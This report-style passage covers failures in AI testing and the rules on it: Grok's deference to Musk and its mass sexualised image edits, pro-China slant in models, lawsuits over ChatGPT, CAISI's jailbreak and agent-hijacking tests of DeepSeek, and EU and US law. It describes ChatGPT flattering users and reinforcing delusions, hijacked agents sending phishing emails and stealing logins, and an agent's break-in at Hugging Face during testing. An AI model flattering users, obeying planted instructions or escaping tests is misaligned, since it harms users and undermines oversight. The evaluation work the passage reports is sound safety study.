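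If the explanation is right, the bias was an accident, because nobody told the model to defer to Musk. Outsiders could do little to check this, because xAI chose to withhold information about the model. It had released Grok 4 without a system card. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, told critics that it had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results, and such tests wouldn't have covered political bias anyway. Samuel Marks, a researcher at the rival developer Anthropic, called the lack of safety reporting "reckless". At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI had signed a commitment to be open about its models' abilities and risks. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* also gives the company no points for disclosing how it obtains training data, information that might have helped to explain the bias.

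Paired political prompts are badly suited to finding this fault, because they ask a model to argue for each side, and Grok 4 searched for Musk's views when users asked for its own opinion. Plushcap reports that Anthropic's test in November 2025 gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 similar scores, which suggests that Grok 4 was fairly even-handed by that measure. xAI's fix may have contributed to the result, but the original model might have scored just as well. A more useful test would have been to ask a few dozen opinion questions with web search switched on, then check what the model had searched for.

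### Political slant in Chinese models

Chinese developers have to follow state content rules on some political subjects, so part of the slant in their models is the state's choice, carried out by the companies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has measured this slant in several open-weight models. Its staff ask politically sensitive questions and compare each answer with a list of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. The score is the average share of those points that the answers agree with.

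Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025, agreed with about 26% of the talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese and 7% in English. Its scores in Spanish and Arabic were minimal. Its score in Chinese was about the same as that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. Two months earlier, NIST, the standards agency that includes CAISI, had reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American ones. CAISI had since expanded its questions, so the two evaluations' scores aren't comparable.

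A tester who used only English would have seen about a quarter of the agreement that appeared in Chinese. CAISI has not always tested for slant in its more recent work. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) covers capabilities, security and safeguards. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026), a joint evaluation with the British institute, covers only cyberattacks. Universities and companies have produced most of the newer measurements of political slant.

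Tests of Chinese models differ somewhat on the form their bias takes. CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, describes a 2026 paper in the journal PNAS Nexus for which nine models were asked 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused 30% to 60% of them and the Western ones at most 3%. When the Chinese models answered, they wrote less, and sometimes disputed the question, left out key facts or made up false ones. Ozerov's tests in October 2026 found that DeepSeek's latest model still refused often, but that other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed the official position instead.

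The difference may be due to newer models or different questions. Either way, counting refusals is becoming a poor way to measure slant, because a model can improve its score by answering with propaganda instead of refusing. In September 2026, the German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics, using the stricter standard of whether the answers were balanced. Only 17% to 41% were, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). In the other cases, the models repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused to answer.

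Ozerov's team asked hundreds of questions in five languages and scored the answers from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China). Most models, including American ones, were more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, though the differences were much larger for Chinese models. Telling Chinese models that they were working for a US company generally reduced the slant, and running them as coding agents instead of chatbots apparently did too.

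The same model can appear critical of the Chinese government in one test and avoid criticizing it in another. Asked in English whether China violates human rights, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and listed the evidence. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports research in which Alibaba's Qwen wouldn't acknowledge the violent suppression of Hong Kong's 2019 protests. A buyer needs test results for the language, setting and task in which its customers will use the model.

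### How much of the slant is deliberate

Some of the slant could be unintended, because models learn from text that governments help to write. Fortune (2026) reports an experiment with Meta's Llama 2 13B, which researchers chose because its training data contained little or no Chinese state media. After they trained it further on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state, its answers were more favorable to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. After 64,000 items, the model switched from calling China an autocracy to calling it democratic.

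That may explain why American models also lean towards Beijing when the question is in Chinese. Ozerov cites Waight and colleagues, who similarly found that models tend to favour a country with little press freedom when users write in its language. News text alone is less likely to teach a model to refuse questions, so the high refusal rates in some Chinese models probably reflect deliberate training. The Jamestown Foundation argues that the party's control of information is built into Chinese models and spreads with them.

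Longer testing by the developer wouldn't remove a slant that the law requires. If Alibaba's testers found that Qwen avoided a forbidden subject, they might record this as a success. People who build on the model elsewhere are the ones who need the extra tests.

### Decision models, autumn 2026

In September 2026, TypeSafe, a company in San Francisco, launched Jev, a "decision model". Software sends this kind of model a question and a few possible answers, and the model returns a probability for each answer. For example, the software might send a job description and an applicant's CV, with "hire" and "reject" as the possible answers. According to TypeSafe's chief executive, a quarter of Fortune 500 companies were using Jev two weeks after its launch. IANS's *Biased Chinese AI models gain ground as firms look to cut costs* (2026) repeats that claim from an article by Max Balafoutis, Alex Colville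 and Shelly Shih in The Strategist, an Australian publication.

Balafoutis and colleagues found that decision models built on Chinese models tended not to choose applicants whose interests included supporting Xinjiang independence. When moderating a discussion board, they were likely to remove jokes about Xi Jinping. Several Western companies had built their decision models on Qwen, apparently because it was cheap and available.

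A company called Hirundo measured the effect with the swapping method. It wrote 496 pairs of requests, one about China and the other a comparable request about somewhere else, and had each model rate how strongly the request deserved to be restricted. Leybovich (2026), in *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias*, reports the average differences on a scale of 100 points:

| Decision model | Extra restriction for requests about China |
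|---|---|
| d3, from vLLM Semantic Router | +23.1 |
| pplx-decider-v1.2, from Perplexity | +16 |
| clef-flash, from Cloudflare | +15.8 |
| Gemini Decision 1, from Google | +5.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions, from OpenAI | −0.2 |

The first three use Qwen, and Leybovich blames Qwen for their bias. Google's own model also shows a small difference, so some of the gap may have another cause. Hirundo released a patch that reduced the differences by 46% to 82% in 17 models, while accuracy on 110,520 other requests fell by at most one point. Hirundo designed the test and makes the patch, so it benefits from large scores. But the test is easy to repeat, because all 496 pairs take about 17 minutes at 60 requests a minute.

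Perplexity and Cloudflare presumably didn't want their products to treat China differently. They inherited the bias from a model whose developer may have put it there on purpose. They could have found it within hours by replacing China with another country in the same prompts and comparing the answers.

Hirundo also reported in October that the security of code from Qwen3-Coder changed with the client named in the system prompt. Ordinary coding tests would miss such a fault because they seldom name a client. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) says that nobody had independently replicated the finding by 1 November and that the Qwen team hadn't responded. Without a replication or an explanation, there is no good basis for calling the fault deliberate or accidental. The finding fits the House Homeland Security Committee's warning that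 ordinary evaluations may not detect how Chinese models differ.

### Disputes over what counts as bias

Anthropic acknowledges that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias", as Axios reports. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, offered one (Federal Register, 2025). It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and treats "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as the main threat to both.

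The order's first example is an unnamed model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers. Google had already called such pictures wrong, so there is little disagreement about them. A prompt for football players is a harder case, because Google considers a range of people a better answer, while the order counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as part of DEI. Read strictly, that wording could cover Google's tuning for variety even where it works as intended. But an untuned model isn't neutral either, since it will reproduce whatever mixture of people its training pictures contained.

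The definition also lists discrimination by race or sex alongside "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", two concepts that people use to explain discrimination. Suppose a developer finds that its model rejects Black applicants more often than others with equal qualifications, and retrains it. The order's ban on discrimination seems to support the retraining, but a critic could call it an ideological adjustment. A name-swapping test would show the unequal treatment, but it would not settle whether the retraining was ideological.

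The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that the policy would push companies to match the administration's views and abandon work against racial and gender bias. Fortune (2025) describes Anthropic publicising its political neutrality as the campaign against "woke AI" intensified, which gives some support to the idea that companies felt pressure. But Anthropic had been reporting its political-bias tests for months before the order. The administration can also reply that any buyer may choose its tools, and the order itself urges the government to be hesitant about regulating private products. That reply is weaker if a developer sells everyone the same model, because terms written for federal agencies then affect the answers the public gets.

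The rules are less strict than the rhetoric around them. A developer may intentionally build in a partisan judgement if the user asks for it or can readily see it. OMB's guidance for agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), restates the order's neutrality principle but omits the words "such as DEI". Agencies may ask vendors for the results of bias tests, for which OMB suggests paired political prompts as one method, and about changes made to comply with a foreign government's rules. Free open-source models, such as a Qwen model downloaded at no cost, are exempt from the contract terms, but OMB tells agencies to check these models themselves before use.

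Researchers who measure pro-China slant have to make similar choices. Ozerov counts an answer as pro-China if it agrees with an official position or describes the government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". By that rule, an accurate answer can count as pro-China if the Chinese government agrees with it. NIST's count of inaccurate and misleading narratives in DeepSeek's models avoids this problem where the facts are clear, but it can't settle questions about values, such as how much authority a government should have. If testers publish their prompts and the models' answers, others can at least rescore the answers using a different definition.

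## Launches with unsafe outputs

Few people would dispute that a chatbot is unsafe if it makes sexual images of children or helps a teenager plan suicide. What the developer knew before launch is often less clear, and it affects whether more testing would have helped. Testers can find a fault that nobody in the company has noticed, but they can do much less if the company already knows about the fault and accepts it, or if the product is working as designed.

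### Grok's edited photographs

At the end of 2025, users of X, which belongs to xAI, could ask Grok's public account to alter a photograph, and Grok would post the result publicly. An article from The Independent, reposted by Newswav, dates the feature to 29 December. Users asked Grok to edit photographs of real women and children to undress them, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual positions.

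On 31 December, Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts. In the next nine days, from 31 December to 8 January, it posted more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many. Musk's posts may have caused much of the increase, but the feature was only two days old, so the effect of his posts can't be separated from that of the launch using these counts.

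### How many of the images were sexual

Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images that Grok posted between 1 and 7 January. One model identified images of women, and the other classified those images as sexual or not. The team checked a selection by hand. At least 41% of the 525,000 images were sexualised images of women. Applying that share to all 4.4 million images gives an estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images of women, which the Times considers conservative.

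The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that researches online abuse, used a broader definition. It counted any image of a man, woman or child in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) reports that CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the more than 4.6 million images Grok posted over 11 days, and classified the sample with the help of AI. CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images, or 65%, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. CCDH identified 101 sexualised images of children.

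Each image in the sample represents about 231 images on X, so the 12,995 sexualised images found correspond to about 3 million on X, and the 101 sexualised images of children to about 23,000. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, that is one sexualised image of a child every 41 seconds.

The estimate for children is much less precise than the total because it is based on only 101 images. The standard error of such a count is roughly its square root, here about 10, so the 95% range is about 81 to 121 images in the sample, or 19,000 to 28,000 on X. The same calculation puts the total within about 30,000 of 3 million. These ranges account for random sampling error but not for mistakes in classification, and it can be hard to tell from a picture whether someone is 17 or 19.

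CCDH also didn't assess consent. Some adults may have asked for a bikini picture of themselves, as Musk apparently did, so the 3 million may include images that weren't abusive. The images of children are abusive regardless of consent.

A third group, AI Forensics, reached similar results. Its *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers more than 20,000 images and 50,000 user requests. It found people in minimal clothing in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Multiplying the two figures gives roughly 43%, close to the Times's 41%.

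| | New York Times | CCDH | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000 | More than 20,000 |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear | People in minimal clothing |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% | 53% |
| Estimated total on X | 1.8 million | 3 million | None given |

AI Forensics also reported that 2% of the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger, about four times the share CCDH reported for children. But AI Forensics' figure includes people who looked 18 and images that weren't sexual, and the group relied on Google's Gemini model to judge age.

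Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its research into hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. The Times did a separate count, so this dispute is less likely to explain CCDH's result.

### What X restricted

X acted in two steps:

| Date | Restriction | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January (9 January according to Newswav) | Only users who paid for certain features could create images with Grok on X | Paying users could still make them |
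| 14 January | Nobody could ask Grok's X account for real people in revealing clothing | Leotards and one-piece swimsuits on X, and sexual images in Grok's own app and website |

Grok had been posting an average of about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, by the Times's estimate, before the first restriction greatly reduced the number. AI Forensics published its findings on 5 January, so X had a warning before it acted.

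Moving the activity into a private app protects people from seeing the pictures on X, and it may reduce the humiliation of a public post. But users can still make pictures in the app and share them elsewhere. Outsiders also can't count images that never appear on a public account, so the Times and CCDH figures leave them out.

### The British and European investigations

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent and sexual images of children, and to remove it quickly. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the case was still open on 14 October and Ofcom had not reached provisional findings.

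Ofcom had by then narrowed its investigation to concentrate on illegal content. It had found that people using some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, a problem not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed this immediately, and Ofcom stopped investigating whether X had met its separate duties to protect children from harmful content, though it may return to this. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

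According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, Ofcom can't investigate Grok's separate service over the production of illegal images, because the Act doesn't cover that kind of generation. The investigation therefore excludes the app and website where people could still make sexual images after 14 January.

The European Commission's investigation was also unfinished on 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026) examined X's record in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. The Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. X had published three annual risk reports, none of which assessed Grok. One listed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

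Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a system related to it, so X should have included Grok in its risk assessment. The Commission has yet to say whether it agrees. If it doesn't, a platform could avoid assessing a risky feature by treating it as a separate product.

### Whether xAI knew

More testing time would probably not have prevented this launch from going wrong. Users got most of the sexual pictures from Grok by asking in plain language, without tricks or rare combinations of words. A tester could have found the problem in a minute with a photograph and a one-line request.

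Grok's safety team also had only two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents reported by the Washington Post and cited by Vergnolle. By an outside estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. A team that small may struggle to test every new feature, let alone delay one that the company's owner is promoting.

The evidence suggests that the pictures of adults in bikinis resulted from the product's design. Musk himself advertised this use, and it remained available elsewhere after X restricted it. Vergnolle goes further and argues that xAI removed safeguards or never built them because it wanted speed, "edginess" and market value. Le Monde, which Vergnolle cites, reported in March that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. No court has ruled on this.

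The images of children are harder to classify. X says it has "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, and no published evidence shows that xAI wanted Grok to make such images. But websites and apps that undress people in photographs already existed, so xAI could have foreseen that some users would upload pictures of children. By 5 January at the latest, it had public evidence that they were doing so, yet X left the feature open to everyone for another three days.

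### The suits over ChatGPT

The legal cases against OpenAI concern conversations instead of pictures. Families, victims of violence and state governments allege that ChatGPT encouraged suicide, reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice or helped people plan attacks. The largest groups of cases are:

| Filed | Plaintiffs | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Parents of Adam Raine, 16 | ChatGPT helped their son plan his suicide |
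| November 2025 | Seven suits for teenagers and adults in California | OpenAI released GPT‑4o too early, despite internal warnings |
| June 2026 | Florida | OpenAI cut GPT‑4o's testing to one week and misled the public about safety |
| September 2026 | Thirty suits for victims of a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada | ChatGPT induced the attacker to act |
| October 2026 | Eight other US states | OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety and testing |

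MLex covered the November suits in *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025), and The Guardian (2026) reported the September ones. The eight states are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the states filed separately on 14 October but share lawyers, and that their complaints have long passages in common. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

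These are allegations. Many of the private cases are now before a single San Francisco court, which has not yet decided whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

### What the states allege about rushed testing

The eight states claim that OpenAI moved from one model to the next without enough safety testing. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that they also accuse the company of misleading people into thinking ChatGPT's testing was adequate. Because the states rely on consumer protection law, they may be able to win by proving that OpenAI's statements were misleading, without necessarily having to show that a longer test would have saved anyone.

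Florida's earlier suit gives more detail on the testing claim. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI learned in early 2024 that Google planned to release a new model that spring, and moved GPT‑4o's launch to the day before Google's. According to the complaint, OpenAI then cut months of necessary testing to one week, and chief executive Sam Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time. Florida is suing both Altman and the company, and includes selling a dangerous product "without adequate safety testing" among the unfair practices it alleges.

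The complaint adds little independent evidence for the single week. Its quotations about a "squeezed" process and a launch party OpenAI planned in advance come from 2024 press coverage. It cites no witness or document for the claim that Altman overruled the safety staff. If OpenAI has to hand over internal messages as the cases proceed, the plaintiffs may be able to prove that claim or may have to drop it.

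Even if OpenAI rushed the tests, the rush may have had little to do with the deaths. The tests compressed into that week covered catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI could have run them for six months without learning how GPT‑4o would talk to a suicidal teenager over many weeks.

The timing also weakens the connection. OpenAI launched GPT‑4o in May 2024, and most of the harm that Florida describes came in 2025 or later. By then the company had changed the model several times and added a memory feature that used details from past chats. It also had a great many real conversations to learn from. Failing to notice problems in those conversations could be a stronger complaint than failing to test for another month before launch.

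Adam Raine died before OpenAI released the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more flattering to users, so that update cannot explain every case. If ChatGPT's answers contributed to his death, the fault was in an earlier version that OpenAI had not withdrawn.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), the company argues that ChatGPT told him more than 100 times to seek help from crisis services or people he trusted. It also says that GPT‑4o passed thorough mental health testing before its release (*OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*). It accuses the family of quoting the chats selectively, and argues that Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act bars their claims. That law has largely protected internet platforms from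 lawsuits.

OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders can't check the figure of 100. But the figure is compatible with the family's account, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one message and say something harmful in the next. A test that scores single replies could miss this.

If OpenAI's count is right, ChatGPT often detected that Raine was in danger, so a better test of whether it could spot suicidal messages would have made little difference. Testers would have needed to follow a long conversation and check what the model did after the first warning, as Anthropic does with its simulated users.

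In a case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it couldn't have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Florida's complaint shows why such conversations are hard to judge. It quotes a question about when the student union was busiest, which would be harmless from almost any other student, and much more alarming questions about how much attention a school shooting would receive. A filter that checks each question separately could miss what they mean together.

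OpenAI answered the eight states by pointing to ChatGPT for Teens, a version introduced in August 2026 with parental controls and stricter limits. It called its protections for young users "industry-leading" and said no system could be perfect. Fortune notes that the states' allegations may all concern incidents from before that version. The states doubt that the current product is any safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media reported in October that some of the new protections didn't work as intended.

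### What OpenAI knew

OpenAI has known about the general risk for years. Florida quotes the company's 2023 technical report on GPT‑4, which warned that the model might give advice on committing crimes in response to unsafe prompts. By May 2025, OpenAI was also testing answers to questions about suicide. Developers can't eliminate every such fault, so they accept some whenever they release a chatbot.

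OpenAI knew less about how the harm could build up over long-term use. Florida describes how ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks over several weeks that he had made a mathematical discovery that could break modern cryptography. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee, studied the logs and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of their exchanges and flattered him in 91%. OpenAI had no standard test for emotional reliance until October 2025, so it may not have known how often GPT‑4o behaved this way.

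Testers could have checked for this behaviour in little extra time. The complaint cites a study by Andrew Clark, a psychiatrist at Boston University, who tested how chatbots respond to distressed teenagers. In 90% of cases, the chatbots supported a depressed girl's wish to stay in her bedroom for a month without human contact. The figure combines several chatbots, so it doesn't give ChatGPT's own failure rate. But if a fault appears in close to 90% of conversations, a tester needs only a few role-plays to find it.

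The plaintiffs see the behaviour as deliberate. Florida calls sycophancy a feature that OpenAI built to keep people talking, collect their data and sell subscriptions. OpenAI calls the flattering update a mistake, and its quick withdrawal supports that. But milder flattery could still result from deliberate decisions, such as rewarding answers that users like. A company can want a friendly product without wanting it to encourage delusions, so the courts may have to decide whether OpenAI should have foreseen that a friendly product could do so.

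The eight states suing OpenAI want penalties, damages, and orders that would make the company change ChatGPT and protect users better. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) adds that some of their demands would restrict work on self-improving AI unless the company can show that the models share human values.

Some of the claims concern harm that happened during testing. The states cite the break-in at Hugging Face, and Iowa has a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. A longer testing window also gives an agent more time to escape from a badly secured test. OpenAI says its review of misaligned models has found nothing close to the Hugging Face break-in.

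### Safety tests of DeepSeek's models

The Chinese developer DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight model. Downloads of its models then rose by nearly 1,000%, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published that September. The evaluation compared R1 and two later DeepSeek models, R1-0528 and V3.1, with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance.

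In one safety test, CAISI sent the models openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safety training. In another, it gave agents malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task, an attack called agent hijacking. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, but it still did much worse than the American ones:

| Test | DeepSeek R1-0528 | American models |
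|---|---|---|
| Responded to malicious requests under a common jailbreak | 94% | 8% |
| Followed hijacking instructions | 12 times as often, on average | Baseline |

In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek's models gave detailed help in 95% to 100% of tests involving harmful requests on subjects such as phishing and malware, while the American models complied in 5% to 12%.

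CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to win. When CAISI published the results, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "American AI dominates". The headline figure for hijacking is also a ratio, so it doesn't show how often the agents failed. DeepSeek's rate would be 12% if the American rate were 1%, and 60% if it were 5%.

Some of the gap could also come from how CAISI ran the tests. According to TechRepublic, it ran copies of the models' weights on local machines instead of using the vendors' own services, which leaves out any filters on DeepSeek's servers. GPT-5 and Opus 4 can't be downloaded, so CAISI presumably used them through their developers' systems, which may include such filters. The test still reflects what a company gets when it downloads DeepSeek's weights and adds no protection. The difference between 94% and 8% is also too large to be explained by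 a few unrepresentative prompts.

### Whether DeepSeek knew

DeepSeek could have found this weakness with a short round of testing before release. CAISI used a common jailbreak that worked 94% of the time, so a single attempt would probably have revealed the problem. CAISI's results don't show whether DeepSeek skipped the test, or ran it and released the models anyway.

DeepSeek had less excuse with later models, because NIST had published the problem. FAR.AI, a research group that tests AI safeguards, reports in *Security Stress Test* that a publicly known jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2 also worked unchanged on its successor, V4-Pro. DeepSeek had therefore either not checked the new model for a known fault or not fixed it.

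Stronger safety training would help protect DeepSeek's users from hijacking, even though anyone who downloads the weights can remove it. The user is the victim of a hijacking and has every reason to keep the protections in place. A business that runs a DeepSeek agent on its email, for example, would benefit from a more resistant model even if criminals could strip the safeguards from their own copies. The training may achieve little against jailbreaks, because a user who is seeking harmful help can remove it.

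An unfixed jailbreak also becomes more dangerous as models improve. A weak model that complies with a request to help with a cyberattack may produce code that doesn't work, while a stronger model that complies just as often can give the attacker usable code. NIST's later evaluation of DeepSeek V4 put the best Chinese models about eight months behind the best American ones in capability.

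## Legal duties and proposals for longer or earlier testing

No major European or American AI rule sets a fixed number of days for testing a model before release. A voluntary EU code comes closest, with a figure of 20 business days. California requires large developers to publish what they tested, and New York will do the same from 2027. The US government has also held back individual models.

### The EU's 20 business days

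The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models on the European market. They must evaluate these models and reduce serious risks, but the Act gives little detail about how. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply.

Companies that sign the code promise to give their evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods. Because this figure is only an example, a developer could argue that a familiar test needs a week, and the Commission could argue that a new one needs three months.

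The promise covers external evaluators as well as the developer's own staff. Signatories must normally use external evaluators before release, with two exceptions. The first applies if a developer started looking early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The second applies if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on quick tests of the relevant abilities, open up no materially different route to harm, and have no known difference likely to raise the risk.

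Any model on the market before July 2025 can serve as the reference model, even if it hasn't passed a full assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The comparison covers only systemic risks, so a cheaper version of an old model could qualify even if it stereotypes people more often.

### How binding the code is

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code and Meta hasn't. Companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information.

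According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that sign the code get a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company following the code complies with the Act. The code's opening, however, states that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. Giving testers 20 days therefore doesn't guarantee that a company has obeyed the law, and a company that gives them five could still be within it if it can show that it met the Act's duties some other way.

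A developer doesn't need EU approval before releasing a model. It decides whether the risks are acceptable and sends a report by launch day to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The full text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lets a developer acting in good faith send an interim report first and the complete one up to 15 business days later. The interim report explains why the developer released the model but needn't include the detailed test results. People could therefore use a flawed model for three weeks before the AI Office sees those results.

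### Updates and bias under the code

The code covers some updates as well as new models. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines the earlier case for releasing it, the developer must repeat the full assessment before the change goes live. Further post-training, new tools and more computing power per answer can count as such changes. But the developer judges whether a change is large enough to trigger this duty. OpenAI considered the GPT‑4o update of April 2025 too subtle to announce, so it would probably not have seen a need for a new assessment.

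Signatories must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

Developers must also consider other possible risks, and the code's examples include discrimination, harm to public mental health, sexual images of children and intimate images made without consent. One of these risks counts as systemic only if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread widely. Bias may fail the first condition, because a small, old model can stereotype people as readily as an advanced one. If a developer considers bias and concludes that it isn't systemic, the code doesn't require the developer to do anything more about it.

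The code does more about everyday harms after release. A signatory with good reason to suspect that its model contributed to a death must report this within 10 days of learning of the model's involvement. The limit is 15 days for serious harm to mental or physical health, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. These reports could speed up corrections, but someone first has to connect the harm to the model.

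### The Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties, demand documents and evaluate a model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to appoint independent experts and access the model, including its source code. *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, allows the Commission to tell a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion.

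In *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, Stan (2026) reports that the powers apply to any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Such evaluations could in principle give public testers time with an unreleased model. But Christoph describes evaluation as a second step, used when a company's documents are insufficient or an expert panel has raised an alarm, so routine checks before every launch are unlikely.

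Staffing also limits enforcement. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had asked for an AI safety unit of 100. They expected the duties to apply to only five to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years.

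### California and New York

California's frontier-AI law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. According to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), the law's main requirement at release is that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish a report on their assessment of catastrophic risks, their evaluations and the role of external evaluators. New York's RAISE Act has the same requirements and takes effect at the start of 2027.

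Neither law sets a minimum testing time. A developer could test for a week, use no external evaluators and still comply with California's SB 53, as long as it reported this honestly. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer promised a testing period in its framework, the promise would become enforceable, so a cautious legal department has a reason to leave it out.

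SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition excludes biased outputs and most of the harm a chatbot does to individuals. For example, a model that unfairly rejected 100,000 job applicants would cause 100,000 separate incidents. A developer must publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified version of a model, but a rewritten system prompt or a change of personality would probably not qualify.

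### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter discusses in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to the Reuters article *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

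These deadlines concern who checks a company's procedures, not how long it tests a model. An auditor may confirm that a company followed its own rules, but that helps little if the rules allow only five days of testing. The January standards could still cover testing time, bias or small updates.

### Releases the US government held back

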